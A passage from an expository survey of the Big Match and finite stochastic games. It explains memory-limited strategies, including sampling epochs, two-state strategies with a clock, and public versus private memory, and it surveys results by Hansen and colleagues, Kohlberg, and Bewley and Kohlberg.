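Suppose Player 2 knew which rounds Player 1 was going to sample. He could declare those rounds safe and all others unsafe. The counter would then only rise, and the probability of stopping in any one sub-epoch of epoch i would be at most

ξ⁴(1−ξ)ⁱ·(1 + (1−ξ) + (1−ξ)² + …) = ξ³(1−ξ)ⁱ.

Since epoch i has i sub-epochs, the total over the whole game is at most ξ³·Σ i(1−ξ)ⁱ = ξ(1−ξ), which is less than ξ. Player 1 would therefore probably never stop, and his running average would tend to 0 because the sampled rounds make up a vanishing share of all rounds. If he did stop, he would do so in a safe round and get 0 forever, so his limsup would be 0 in either case.

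Every fixed sampling schedule has this weakness, since Player 2 can tailor his reply to it. A random schedule has it too if Player 2 can see Player 1's memory. In *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, Hansen and colleagues note that this is why the strategy depends critically on private memory.

With private memory, Player 2 learns nothing about the sample from a live game, because Player 1 has continued in both sampled and unsampled rounds. Player 2 must therefore choose each declaration without knowing whether it will be sampled. So in a long sub-epoch, the share of safe rounds in the sample is likely to be close to the share in the whole sub-epoch.

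The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy needs no such secrecy, because Player 2 cannot declare a round unsafe without lowering its counter.

### Stopping rarely hurts

The proof of the limsup guarantee has two parts. The first limits the damage from wrong stops. Within one sub-epoch of epoch i, let w be the probability that Player 1 stops in an unsafe round and l the probability that he stops in a safe one, given that the game was live when the sub-epoch began. Then

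l ≤ ξ³(1−ξ)ⁱ + w/(1−ξ).

The pairing argument for Kohlberg's rule gives this inequality almost unchanged. The first term bounds the total risk at the unpaired first crossings.

Player 1 resets his counter at the start of every sub-epoch. Repeated restarts made the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy fail in the earlier example because each one added the same risk of a wrong stop. With the head start, the unpaired risk shrinks geometrically from epoch to epoch, so the risks have a finite sum. For ξ = 0.1, a sub-epoch of epoch 10 adds at most 0.00035 to this sum, and a sub-epoch of epoch 100 adds less than 3 × 10⁻⁸.

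Let W and L be the corresponding probabilities for the whole game. Adding up over all sub-epochs gives

L ≤ ξ + W/(1−ξ), and therefore L − W ≤ 2ξ.

A wrong stop is thus at most slightly more likely than a right one, whatever Player 2 does. In Hansen and colleagues' formulation, if the total probability of stopping is at least √ξ, then the conditional probability that a stop is right is at least 1/2 − √ξ.

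### A persistently low share of safe rounds forces a stop

The second part concerns plays in which Player 1 never stops. As before, it is enough to consider opponents who fix all their declarations in advance. By the lemma, if the limsup of the share of safe rounds is below 1/2, Player 1 stops with probability 1.

Suppose the limsup is at most 1/2 − δ for some δ > 0. From some round on, the share of safe rounds to date is always at most 1/2 − δ/2. Take two later rounds that both end sub-epochs, with the second at least 4/δ times as late as the first. The rounds up to the first make up at most a fraction δ/4 of the rounds up to the second, so the share of safe rounds between the two is at most 1/2 − δ/4. At least one sub-epoch between them therefore has a share no higher than that. Repeating this with ever later rounds gives infinitely many such sub-epochs.

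In each of these, Player 1 takes about i² random samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expectation, the share of safe rounds in the sample exceeds 1/2 − δ/8 with probability at most

2·exp(−δ²(i²−1)/32).

This is below 1/2 when i is large. If the sample share is at most 1/2 − δ/8, unsafe samples outnumber safe ones by at least about δi²/4. When i is large enough, that difference exceeds i, so the counter falls to −i or lower and the stopping probability reaches its maximum, ξ⁴. A sub-epoch needs i² samples because a fixed multiple of i would detect only shares that were a fixed distance below 1/2.

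Player 1 therefore stops with probability at least ξ⁴/2 in each sufficiently late sub-epoch with a low share, if the game is still live. There are infinitely many of these sub-epochs, so he is certain to stop eventually.

The two parts combine easily. If there is a positive probability that Player 1 never stops, the limsup of the share of safe rounds must be at least 1/2. His expected limsup is then at least

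W + (1 − W − L)/2 = 1/2 − (L − W)/2 ≥ 1/2 − ξ.

If he is certain to stop, the expected limsup is W, and the same bound holds because W + L = 1. Hansen and colleagues set ξ = ε² and use the conditional form of the first lemma to get 1/2 − ε, although the direct sum shows that ξ = ε is small enough.

Neither part of the proof limits how fast F may grow, so Player 1 can make the epochs long enough for his memory use to grow as slowly as he likes, provided it is still unbounded. For every unbounded nondecreasing function s and every ε > 0, he has a limsup ε-optimal strategy that uses O(s(T)) bits by round T. The memory bound holds only with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, because an unusual run of samples could take him through the epochs too quickly.

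For example, suppose the epoch lengths are 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ and so on, where each length after the first is 2 to the power of the one before. By the end of epoch 6, Player 1 has used at most 4·6⁶ = 186,624 memory states, which is less than 18 bits. No physical process will last 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rounds, but the memory still has to grow after that because, as Hansen and colleagues point out, a constant amount is not enough even for the limsup.

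### Doubling epochs also secure the liminf

The second lemma requires the share of safe rounds to stay low. For the liminf, Player 1 must also respond when the share keeps falling below 1/2 and recovering. He can do so if the epochs do not grow too fast, and Hansen and colleagues prove this for F(i) = 2ⁱ.

With this choice, about as many rounds come before epoch i as belong to it. To lower the running average noticeably, Player 2 therefore has to keep the share of safe rounds low for a substantial part of an epoch. If the average falls to 1/2 − δ or lower infinitely often, then either infinitely many whole epochs have a share of safe rounds of at most 1/2 − δ/4, or the average is at least 1/2 − δ/2 at the start of every late epoch. In the second case, Player 2 must bring the average down from there, which takes a stretch with a low share of safe rounds lasting at least about δ/4 times the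 length of the epoch.

In both cases the stretch covers a fixed fraction of the epoch, while a single sub-epoch covers only 1/i of it. Once i is large, the stretch contains complete sub-epochs, and at least one of them has a share of at most 1/2 − δ/8. By the same sampling argument as before, Player 1 stops with probability at least ξ⁴/2 in each of infinitely many sub-epochs, so he is certain to stop if the liminf of the share is below 1/2. The same sum as for the limsup gives an expected liminf of at least 1/2 − ξ.

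Round T falls in an epoch numbered about log T, so the number of memory states is at most a power of log T. Player 1 therefore uses O(log log T) bits, again with probability at least 1 − δ. At round 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound of 4i⁶ states corresponds to about 62 bits, compared with about 1,000 for the full count. Hansen and colleagues extend both results to all absorbing games, with some extra memory that depends on ε and the size of the game but not on T.

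The 2016 theorem covers only the liminf, but in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen and colleagues describe the strategy as ε-optimal in their stronger sense, which also requires the uniform guarantee.

That guarantee can start extremely late. To get 1/2 − ε with ε = 0.1, the 2016 paper sets ξ = 0.01, so Player 1 never stops with probability above ξ⁴ = 10⁻⁸ in a sampled round. The first 140 epochs contain about 97 million samples and last about 3·10⁴² rounds. If Player 2 declares them all unsafe, the game is still running at the end with probability at least 0.37, and Player 1 has received nothing. The direct sum also allows ξ = 0.1, with which Player 1 stops within a million rounds in more than 95% of plays against the same opponent. The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 4 also guarantees 0.4, and it stops by round 5.

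### How short, deep dips defeat the liminf

If each epoch is much longer than everything before it, Player 2 can ruin the running average at the beginning of an epoch, before Player 1 has taken enough samples to notice. Take F(i) = (i!)³. This satisfies the conditions on F, since F(1) = 1 and each epoch is (i+1)³ ≥ 8 times as long as the last. The sampling probability is

i³/F(i) = 1/((i−1)!)³ = 1/F(i−1),

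so in epoch i Player 1 takes on average one sample in every F(i−1) rounds, a period as long as the whole previous epoch.

Player 2 wants to declare the first F(i)/(2i²) rounds of each epoch unsafe and the rest safe. He cannot see exactly when an epoch begins, because its start depends on Player 1's hidden samples. But the lengths of late sub-epochs are close to their expected values with high probability, and the epochs before epoch i last only slightly more than F(i−1) rounds in total. Player 2 can therefore begin his unsafe stretch at round 2F(i−1), when epoch i has almost certainly started but most of it remains.

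The stretch lasts F(i)/(2i²) = (i/2)·F(i−1) rounds. At most 2F(i−1) of the rounds before it were safe, so if the game is still live, the running average at its end is at most

2F(i−1) / (2F(i−1) + (i/2)·F(i−1)) = 4/(i+4),

which tends to 0. Player 2 then declares safe until round 2F(i). The unsafe stretch makes up only about 1/(4i²) of the rounds up to that point, so the average returns almost to 1 before the next dip.

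During the unsafe stretch, Player 1 takes about i/2 samples. Before it, he has seen only safe samples in this epoch, so his counter is at 0 or higher when the stretch begins. After i/2 unsafe samples it is still at −i/2 or higher, so the head start of i is only half used up. With M samples in the stretch, the probability that he stops there is at most

ξ⁴·((1−ξ)ⁱ + (1−ξ)ⁱ⁻¹ + … + (1−ξ)ⁱ⁻ᴹ⁺¹) ≤ ξ³(1−ξ)ⁱ⁻ᴹ.

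For M = i/2 this is ξ³(1−ξ)^(i/2), which falls geometrically as i grows. The number of samples actually varies around i/2, but this does not rescue Player 1. Averaging the bound over M gives at most

ξ³·e⁻ᶜⁱ, where c = ξ(1−2ξ)/(2(1−ξ)),

and c is positive whenever ξ < 1/2. The chances of stopping in the dips therefore have a finite sum, roughly 2ξ² at most when ξ is small. The next table shows single dips for ξ = 0.01, with exactly i/2 samples in each.

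| Epoch i | Samples in the dip | Running average after the dip, at most | Probability of stopping in the dip, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.286 | 5·10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 50 | 0.038 | 2.4·10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.004 | 7·10⁻⁹ |

Player 2 can reduce the total further by declaring every round safe until a late epoch and only then beginning the dips. This also makes it as unlikely as he wishes that any dip begins before its epoch does. There are then three possible outcomes:

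- Player 1 stops in a safe round and gets 0 forever.
- Player 1 stops during a dip and gets 1 forever. Player 2 can make the probability of this as small as he likes.
- Player 1 never stops, and his running average has limsup 1 and liminf 0.

With ξ = ε, the strategy is limsup ε-optimal. But Player 2 can make the expected liminf arbitrarily close to 0, so under the liminf criterion the strategy guarantees no more than the lowest payoff. It is also not uniform ε-optimal for any ε < 1/2, because the expected running average is close to 0 at the end of every late dip, and these dips end at the same times in every play.

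The comparison with the doubling epochs again uses ξ = 0.01. If Player 2 has declared every round safe up to the start of epoch 1,000 and now wants to bring the average down to 0.4, he has to declare all of epoch 1,000 and part of the next one unsafe. Player 1 takes a billion samples in epoch 1,000, and his stopping probability is at its maximum of 10⁻⁸ in all but the first 1,000 samples of each sub-epoch. The game continues past that epoch with probability less than 1 in 20,000.

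### What remains open about very small memory

Hansen and colleagues do not know how to estimate Player 2's behaviour accurately enough with considerably less than log log T bits of memory, and low payoffs can go undetected if high payoffs accompany them. The example with F(i) = (i!)³ shows that even log log T bits are not enough for this construction unless the epochs have suitable lengths. In that example, round T falls in an epoch numbered about log T/(3 log log T), so the number of bits is still of order log log T. At round 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on the number of memory states is 39 bits instead of 62.

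If Player 1 uses the construction with memory of a lower order than log log T, Player 2 can always force the dips. With so little memory, F must eventually exceed 2 to the power iᵃ for every a. The ratio F(i)/F(i−1) must therefore exceed i⁵ for infinitely many i, because otherwise F(i) would grow no faster than a constant times (i!)⁵, which is too slow. In an epoch where the ratio is above i⁵, Player 2 can declare i·F(i−1) rounds unsafe, which is enough to bring the average close to 0, and the expected number of these rounds that Player 1 samples is below 1/i. By choosing a sufficiently sparse set of such epochs, Player 2 can make it very unlikely that Player 1 ever samples an unsafe round.

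This result covers only strategies of this form. Hansen and colleagues write that the limit of log log T seems inherent to their techniques, but they leave open whether some other strategy with very little memory could secure the liminf. The later strategy with two memory states does secure it, but it also uses a clock, and storing the stage number in memory instead would take about log T bits.

### How small the probabilities must be

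Saving memory with very long epochs requires Player 1 to generate events of very small probability, such as sampling one particular round out of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Hansen and colleagues measure this by a strategy's *patience*, the reciprocal of the smallest nonzero probability in it, including the probabilities of moving between memory states as well as those of stopping and continuing. Near the end of an epoch, the patience of their strategy is about T.

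They prove that some probabilities of this kind are unavoidable when memory is small. Suppose that by round T Player 1 uses at most f(T) memory states, except with probability δ. Let f grow without bound, but more slowly than ¼ log T, with the logarithm taken to base 1/ε. If every nonzero probability in these states is at least

T^(−1/(2f(T)))

for all large T, Player 2 can hold the expected limsup to δ + 2ε. A good strategy must therefore use smaller probabilities than this at arbitrarily late times, even if it aims only at the limsup. For scale, at T = 10¹⁰⁰ the threshold is 10⁻⁵ with ten memory states and 10⁻¹⁰ with five.

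In the proof, Player 2 plays in phases, each 1/ε times as long as the one before. He declares the first 1 − ε fraction of each phase unsafe. In the rest, he declares each round safe with probability 1 − ε. If Player 1 never stops, his running average is at most about ε in the long run, so he needs to stop during one of the long unsafe parts.

The mostly safe part just before makes this nearly impossible. If Player 1's current memory state can lead to a stop at all, it can do so within f(T) rounds. Each step on the way needs a suitable declaration, which has probability at least ε, and a random choice by Player 1, which has at least the threshold probability. The chance of completing all f(T) steps is therefore at least

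ε^f(T) · T^(−1/2) ≥ T^(−1/4) · T^(−1/2) = T^(−3/4).

The mostly safe part contains on the order of T/f(T) separate opportunities for this, so Player 1 almost certainly stops there, usually in a safe round. If he has not stopped before the unsafe part begins, he has almost certainly reached memory states from which he cannot stop during the unsafe part.

The exponent 1/f(T) reflects a way to produce small probabilities from larger ones. A player with f(T) memory states can create an event of probability 1/T by requiring f(T) successes in a row, each with probability T^(−1/f(T)), and counting them. With about log T states, each success can be a fair coin toss. For example, 40 heads in a row have a probability of about one in a trillion, and the player needs only a small counter to recognise them.

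Since O(log log T) bits give enough states for this, Hansen and colleagues can modify their liminf strategy so that a simple computer program can run it with at most one fair coin toss per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program needs O(log log T + log k) bits of memory to come within 2⁻ᵏ of the value. The limsup strategies that use even less memory cannot work this way, because with a fair coin every probability would stay far above the threshold.

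## How much memory each criterion requires

In the Big Match, Player 1 can meet all three criteria with a clock and two memory states, provided that he updates the memory at random and hides it from Player 2. If he has a clock but updates the memory deterministically or lets Player 2 see it, finite memory fails for the liminf and uniform criteria, and what it can guarantee under the limsup is unknown. Without a clock, finite memory is worthless under every criterion.

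In a *memory-based strategy*, Player 1 starts each round in a memory state. He chooses his action based on that state and the current state of the game, then updates his memory state after seeing Player 2's action. If he has a clock, both the action and the update may also depend on the round number, which does not count as memory. The update may be deterministic or random. The memory is *public* if Player 2 sees the current memory state before each round, and *private* otherwise. Deterministic memory is always public in effect, because Player 2 can work out the memory state from the strategy and the play so far.

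A stationary strategy has one memory state and no clock, and a Markov strategy adds a clock. A strategy has *finite memory* if it uses a bounded number of memory states. The Blackwell–Ferguson counter is deterministic and needs no clock, but its number of memory states grows in proportion to the number of rounds n. The sampling strategy with doubling epochs also needs no clock, and with high probability its private random memory uses only a power of log n states.

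Hansen and colleagues point out in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that a good public-memory strategy guarantees the same payoff even if the opponent reads its memory. This is a practical advantage when a computer runs the strategy and keeps backups, because an opponent who can read any one copy of a private memory can exploit the strategy that uses it.

### Finite memory without a clock

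Suppose Player 1 uses the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy but caps its counter at 100. If Player 2 always declares safe, the counter reaches 100 and stays there, and Player 1 stops with probability 1/10,201 in every later round. With probability 1, he eventually stops in a safe round and gets 0. If he instead never stops at the cap, Player 2 can raise the counter to 100 and from then on declare unsafe at 100 and safe at 99. Player 1 then stops in a safe round with probability 1/10,000 at each visit to 99 and can never stop in an unsafe one.

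Every finite memory without a clock has a similar weakness, even if it is random and private. The argument simplifies the one that Hansen and colleagues use for the bound on small probabilities in *The Big Match in Small Space*. Let M be the number of memory states and η the smallest nonzero probability in the strategy. Player 2 picks a small δ > 0, declares each round safe with probability 1 − δ for a long time, and then declares every round unsafe.

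As in that proof, from any memory state that can lead to a stop, Player 1 stops within M rounds with at least a fixed probability, here (δη)ᴹ. After a long enough first phase, he has therefore almost certainly either stopped or reached a memory state from which he can never stop. If he stopped, the round was unsafe with probability only δ. If he can never stop, the payoff is 0 in every later round. Player 2 can thus keep the expected limsup as close to 0 as he likes, so these strategies are worthless under all three criteria.

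Grand-Clément and Vieille note that finite automata also cannot be ε-optimal at every small discount rate when ε is small. Player 1 still fails if he chooses one of several automata at random before play begins. Hansen and colleagues credit this result to a 1989 thesis by Amitai. In *The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014) prove a related result for finite stochastic games with payoffs between 0 and 1. If Player 1 can guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to 1 with deterministic finite memory and no clock, he can also do so with stationary strategies.

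A clock-free strategy that guarantees more than 0 must therefore make at least one new memory state reachable in every round. If some round added no new state, no later round would either, and the memory would be finite. So by round n, at least n memory states must be reachable under some sequence of declarations. When the updating is random, most of these states can be extremely unlikely, which is why smaller memory bounds for clock-free strategies can hold only with high probability.

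### Finite memory that Player 2 can follow

With a clock, Player 1 can let his stopping probabilities shrink over time, so they no longer have the fixed lower bound η. Hansen and colleagues prove that, even with a clock, finite memory is worthless for the liminf if he updates it deterministically.

In their proof, Player 2 keeps a table with one cell for each pair of a round and a memory state, and writes in each cell what he will declare there. He starts with "safe" everywhere. Because the memory updates deterministically, the game follows a single path through the table until it stops. If Player 1's expected liminf against this table is at least 2δ, the game has a positive chance of never stopping, so the stopping probabilities along the path have a finite sum. Player 2 picks a round after which the remaining stopping probabilities have a tiny sum, and changes all later cells on the path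 to "unsafe".

Player 2 repeats this with the new table and path. He makes the remaining sums small enough to keep the total chance of a stop in an unsafe round below δ over all revisions. If the expected liminf is still at least 2δ, the liminf share of safe cells on the path must be at least δ. Each revision therefore makes at least a fraction δ/M of the table unsafe in the long run, so Player 2 succeeds after at most M/δ revisions.

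The proof covers only the liminf because its last step needs each path to have many safe cells at every late horizon. Under the limsup, each path might have many safe cells only at a few widely spaced horizons, and the fractions from different revisions would not have to add up.

If Player 1 updates public memory at random, Player 2 can no longer predict the path through the table, but he can still use the table because he sees the memory state. Hansen and colleagues prove that for every δ > 0 he can keep limsup E[r̄ₙ] at or below δ. He again revises the table repeatedly, this time changing late cells that a live game reaches with noticeable probability, and before play begins he picks one table at random from the long list of successive revisions.

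If Player 1 expects at least δ in some late round against one of these tables, the next table has a new unsafe cell in that round. A round has only M cells, so this can happen with at most M of the tables. With more than (M+1)/δ tables, Player 1's expected payoff in every late round is less than 2δ. For M = 2 and δ = 0.01, 301 tables keep it below 0.02.

This result rules out the uniform and liminf guarantees, and it includes deterministic updating as a special case. It does not settle the limsup criterion, because E[limsup r̄ₙ] can exceed limsup E[r̄ₙ].

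### Two memory states and a clock

Whether finite memory with a clock could be enough was open for a long time. Hansen and colleagues answered the question in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* with a strategy that has two memory states, which we can call *alert* and *passive*. Player 1 divides the game into epochs of fixed lengths and is alert at the start of each one. He also fixes a small number ξ between 0 and 1/2. In an epoch of s rounds, he plays as follows:

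- When passive, he continues until the epoch ends.
- When alert in round j, he stops with probability qⱼ/(1 − q₁ − … − qⱼ₋₁), where qⱼ = ξ(1−ξ)ˢ⁻ʲ.
- If he was alert and continued, he stays alert after an unsafe declaration. After a safe one, he stays alert with probability (1−ξ)² and otherwise becomes passive.

Equivalently, before the epoch, Player 1 plans to stop at round j with probability qⱼ, and makes no plan to stop with the remaining probability, (1−ξ)ˢ. During the epoch, he samples each round independently with probability 1 − (1−ξ)². He stops at the planned round only if every round he sampled before it was unsafe.

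The player only has to remember whether he has sampled a safe round. He does not have to remember the planned round, because in each round he can use the clock to decide whether to stop, with the right conditional probability.

To find the probability that he stops in round j, let S′ be the number of safe rounds before it in the epoch. He must have planned to stop in round j and sampled none of these safe rounds, which has probability

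qⱼ·(1−ξ)^(2S′) = ξ(1−ξ)^(s−1+D),

where D is the number of safe rounds minus the number of unsafe ones before round j. As in Kohlberg's rule, the probability falls geometrically as the difference rises. Here, however, Player 1 never counts anything.

Let w and l be the probabilities that he stops in an unsafe and in a safe round of the epoch, and let S be the total number of safe rounds in it. Then

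w − (1−ξ)l = (1−ξ)^(2S) − (1−ξ)ˢ.

The final exponent here is s, the length of the epoch. Hansen and colleagues prove the identity by pairing upward and downward moves of D, but it also follows from tracking the number (1−ξ)^(s+D). An unsafe round lowers D by 1 and raises this number by exactly the probability of stopping in that round. A safe round lowers the number by 1−ξ times the probability of stopping in that round. The total change over the epoch is therefore w − (1−ξ)l. Since D starts at 0 and ends at 2S − s, the number starts at (1−ξ)ˢ and ends at (1−ξ)^(2S).

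The order of Player 2's declarations within an epoch therefore does not affect w − (1−ξ)l. The table shows this quantity for an epoch of 30 rounds with ξ = 0.1.

| Safe rounds out of 30 | w − 0.9·l |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.489 |
| 6 | 0.240 |
| 9 | 0.108 |
| 12 | 0.037 |
| 15 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.041 |

If Player 2 declares fewer than half of the rounds safe, right stops outweigh wrong ones. If he declares more than half safe, wrong stops can outweigh right ones, but by at most (1−ξ)ˢ, and a longer epoch makes this loss smaller.

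### How Player 1 joins the epochs

Player 1 carries no information from one epoch to the next, so the epoch lengths must keep the sum of the possible losses small and guarantee that Player 1 stops if Player 2 keeps the share of safe rounds low in too many epochs.

The length of epoch i is the largest integer sᵢ for which (1−ξ)^(sᵢ) is at least 1/i^(1+ξ). For ξ = 0.1, this is about 10.4 ln i. The possible loss in epoch i is then less than 2/i^(1+ξ), and these bounds have a finite sum because the exponent is above 1. To bring the sum below ξ, Player 1 replaces enough early epochs with single rounds in which he always continues. Summing the identity over all epochs gives W − (1−ξ)L > −ξ, where W and L are the probabilities of ever stopping rightly and wrongly. Hence L − W < 2ξ, as with the sampling strategy.

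An epoch is *bad* if its share of safe rounds is at most (1−ξ)/2, which is 45% for ξ = 0.1. In a bad epoch, (1−ξ)^(2S) is at least 1/i^((1+ξ)(1−ξ)) = 1/i^(1−ξ²). This exponent is below 1, so the sum of these numbers is infinite if every epoch is bad. With ξ = 0.1, the exponents are 1.1 for the losses and 0.99 for the bad epochs. Much shorter epochs would let the losses accumulate without limit, and much longer ones would make stops in bad epochs too rare.

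Since W − (1−ξ)L is at most 1, adding back the possible losses gives

Σ P(the game is live when epoch i begins)/i^(1−ξ²) < 2,

where the sum runs over all bad epochs after the early single rounds. The bound is the same for every sequence of declarations.

### How the proof splits by criterion

The inequality L − W < 2ξ controls the permanent payoffs under both criteria. The liminf and the uniform guarantee have separate estimates for the rounds before a stop.

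For the liminf, we fix Player 2's declarations and consider plays in which Player 1 never stops. Suppose these plays have probability π > 0. The game is live at the start of every epoch with probability at least π, so the sum of 1/i^(1−ξ²) over bad epochs is less than 2/π. If bad epochs made up at least a fixed fraction c > 0 of the first n epochs for infinitely many n, they would contribute at least about c·n^(ξ²) to the sum for each such n, so the sum would be unbounded. Their share must therefore tend to 0. Because epoch lengths grow so slowly, the share of rounds in bad epochs also tends to 0.

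In almost every play without a stop, the liminf is at least (1−ξ)/2, so the expected liminf is at least 1/2 − 3ξ/2. This argument does not give a single deadline that works against every strategy of Player 2, because π and the time at which bad epochs become rare both depend on Player 2's declarations.

For the uniform guarantee, the expected share of rounds in bad epochs that begin while the game is live must be small from one stage on, whatever Player 2 does. For some constant K that depends on ξ, each epoch takes up at most a fraction K/n of the rounds in the first n epochs. For i ≤ n, 1/n is at most n^(−ξ²)/i^(1−ξ²), so the expected share is at most

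2K/n^(ξ²),

apart from the early single rounds. No opponent can slow this decrease. Hansen and colleagues prove that, in payoffs of 0 and 1, the expected running average is eventually at least 1/2 − 5ξ/2, with the same deadline for all opponents.

This deadline is extremely late. For ξ = 0.1, Player 1 continues through about 10²³ single rounds before his first real epoch, and Player 2 can declare them all unsafe. The bound on the expected share falls below ξ only after more than 10¹³⁰ epochs. The guaranteed payoff is then 0.25, which the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with N = 2 secures from round 12 on.

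### Why randomness and secrecy replace counting

In the two-state strategy, the clock tells Player 1 how many rounds have passed, and each safe round multiplies his chance of still being alert by (1−ξ)². He knows very little about the past in any one play, but his stopping probabilities, averaged over his random choices, depend on Player 2's declarations almost as if he had counted them.

This strategy works only if Player 2 cannot see whether Player 1 is alert. Suppose Player 2 can see this, and declares safe while Player 1 is alert and unsafe once Player 1 is passive. For ξ = 0.1, Player 1 stays alert for about five rounds on average, while the first real epoch lasts about 550 rounds and later ones are longer. The probability that Player 1 ever stops is less than 0.12, and any stop comes in a safe round. If he never stops, his running average tends to 0. The strategy therefore fails even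 for the limsup when Player 2 can see the memory.

Player 1 can also keep his memory state secret by drawing a code before play begins. Hansen and colleagues describe a construction in which he shows Player 2 his state every round, but under labels set by the code. With two states, "alert" and "passive", the code has a new random bit for each round that determines whether the names are swapped, so Player 2 learns nothing from the labels. In this sense, any private finite-memory strategy is a random mixture of public ones, but the mixture involves infinitely many of them.

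Player 1 starts afresh in each epoch, so he could also play the two-state strategy by looking back at the declarations in the current epoch, which number at most a constant times (log t)/ξ at round t. Looking back over a fixed number of rounds would not be enough for the liminf or the uniform guarantee, because this is a form of finite memory with deterministic updating. Hansen and colleagues leave open how far back he needs to look.

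Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2021) prove in *Absorbing games with a clock and two bits of memory* that a clock and three memory states are enough in every absorbing game. It remains open whether a clock and some finite number of memory states are enough for finite stochastic games in general.

### Logarithmic public memory

Player 1 doesn't need private memory if his memory can grow. Hansen and colleagues prove that in every finite stochastic game, for every ε > 0, he has a uniform ε-optimal strategy that uses O(log n) public memory states in the first n rounds. This memory bound always holds if memory updates may depend on the stage number, and otherwise holds with probability close to 1.

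The strategy replaces an exact counter with an approximate one. The approximate counter can take only the values B, γB, γ²B and so on, where B is a large constant and γ = 1 + ε/9, so Player 1 needs to store only the exponent. When an exact counter would change by c, he moves the approximate one to a neighbouring value with a small probability, chosen so that the expected change is c.

In a live round of the Big Match, c is 1/2 + ε/2 after a safe declaration and −1/2 + ε/2 after an unsafe one. With ε = 0.1 and the counter at 10,000, the next value up is about 10,111. A safe round moves the counter up to that value with probability about 1/200, and an unsafe round moves it one step down with probability about 1/240. About 1,250 upward steps multiply the counter by a million.

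When the counter is at s, Player 1 plays an optimal strategy for the discounted game with rate 1/(s·(ln s)²). At s = 10,000, his stopping probability in the Big Match is therefore about 1 in 850,000. Player 2 can see all this but cannot exploit it, because he does not know in advance whether his next declaration will move the counter. To raise the counter in expectation, he has to declare rounds safe, which gives Player 1 a payoff as long as Player 1 continues.

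The proof establishes the uniform guarantee and therefore the limsup guarantee. The exact Blackwell–Ferguson counter matches the payoffs in every play, which also yields the liminf guarantee, whereas the approximate counter matches them only in expectation. Hansen and colleagues leave open whether O(log n) public states can also secure the liminf, whether the uniform criterion needs that many, and how few are enough for the limsup.

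The 2016 question about the liminf with very small private memory and no clock also remains open, judging by the results surveyed in the May 2025 paper.

The table gives the number of memory states that Player 1 needs in the first n rounds of the Big Match, up to constant factors where it depends on n. "Unbounded" means that no finite number of states is enough. Cells marked "open" give the known lower and upper bounds as of May 2025. In the rows with random updating and no clock, the upper bounds hold with high probability.

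| Clock | Updating | Visibility | Limsup | Liminf | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Deterministic | Public | n | n | n |
| No | Random | Public | open: unbounded to log n | open: unbounded to n | open: unbounded to log n |
| No | Random | Private | unbounded, but as slowly growing as he likes | open: unbounded to a power of log n | open: unbounded to log n |
| Yes | Deterministic | Public | open: 2 to n | open: unbounded to n | open: unbounded to n |
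| Yes | Random | Public | open: 2 to log n | open: unbounded to n | open: unbounded to log n |
| Yes | Random | Private | 2 | 2 | 2 |

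## Finite stochastic games in general

In every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions, the value is the same whether the payoff is the limsup or the liminf of the running average. Game theorists proved this almost 25 years after Gillette introduced the Big Match, by generalising Blackwell and Ferguson's counting strategy first to absorbing games and then to all finite stochastic games.

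### Absorbing games

Kohlberg proved in 1974 that the n-round values of an absorbing game always converge. If both players have the same information during play, the limit is also the value of the infinite game. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (Kwon, Wan and Ziliotto, 2023) describes his method. Kohlberg uses results about how small changes in payoffs affect the value of a matrix game to reduce the problem from many actions for Player 1 to two. The reduced problem is much like the Big Match, and Kohlberg gives an explicit formula for the probability of each action as a function of past play.

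Later work by Rosenberg and Sorin provides a test for finding the value. Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, state it as follows. Guess that the live state is worth w, and let T be the value of the one-round game with payoff

λ·(stage payoff) + (1−λ)·(worth of the next state).

If T exceeds w by at least a fixed multiple of λ for all small λ, the guess is too low. If T falls short of w by at least such a multiple, the guess is too high. In the Big Match, Player 1 balances the two columns by stopping with probability λ/(1+λ), which gives

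T − w = λ(1 − 2w)/(1+λ).

This changes sign at w = 1/2, the value of the game.

The same test works for the absorbing game from Renault's tutorial whose discounted value is 1/(1+√λ):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 this round, and play goes on | 1 in this and every later round |
| **Bottom** | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

Here T = 1/(2 − (1−λ)w), and T − w has the same sign as (1−w)² − λw² for w between 0 and 1. Every guess w below 1 is therefore too low once λ is small enough, and the limit value is 1. For a fixed λ, the discounted value is the guess w that satisfies T = w, so (1−w)² = λw².

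### Discounted and finite-horizon values

The last equation is a small example of what Bewley and Kohlberg found in 1976 for all finite stochastic games. For each λ, finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the discounted values and the optimal stationary strategies. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, one can eliminate the strategies and still describe the values by finitely many polynomial inequalities. It follows that, for small λ, the discounted value from each starting state z is a power series in some fractional power of λ:

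v_λ(z) = c₀(z) + c₁(z)·λ^(1/K) + c₂(z)·λ^(2/K) + …,

where K is a positive integer. In the Big Match, only the constant term is nonzero. In Renault's game, K is 2.

The series implies that v_λ(z) converges to c₀(z) as λ tends to 0 and that it has *bounded variation*, meaning the total distance it moves on the way to its limit is finite. Convergence alone does not imply bounded variation. For example, the function λ·sin(1/λ) tends to 0, but it oscillates so often near 0 that it covers an infinite total distance.

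Bewley and Kohlberg also proved that the n-round values vₙ have the same limit. Renault gives a short proof, which he believes is Neyman's, that compares vₙ with wₙ, the discounted value at rate 1/n. Let Ψ(u) be the value of a one-round game in which the players receive the stage payoff plus u(z′) if the next state is z′. Then

n·vₙ = Ψ((n−1)·vₙ₋₁) and n·wₙ = Ψ((n−1)·wₙ).

If we change u by at most some amount in every state, Ψ(u) changes by at most the same amount. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states, we get

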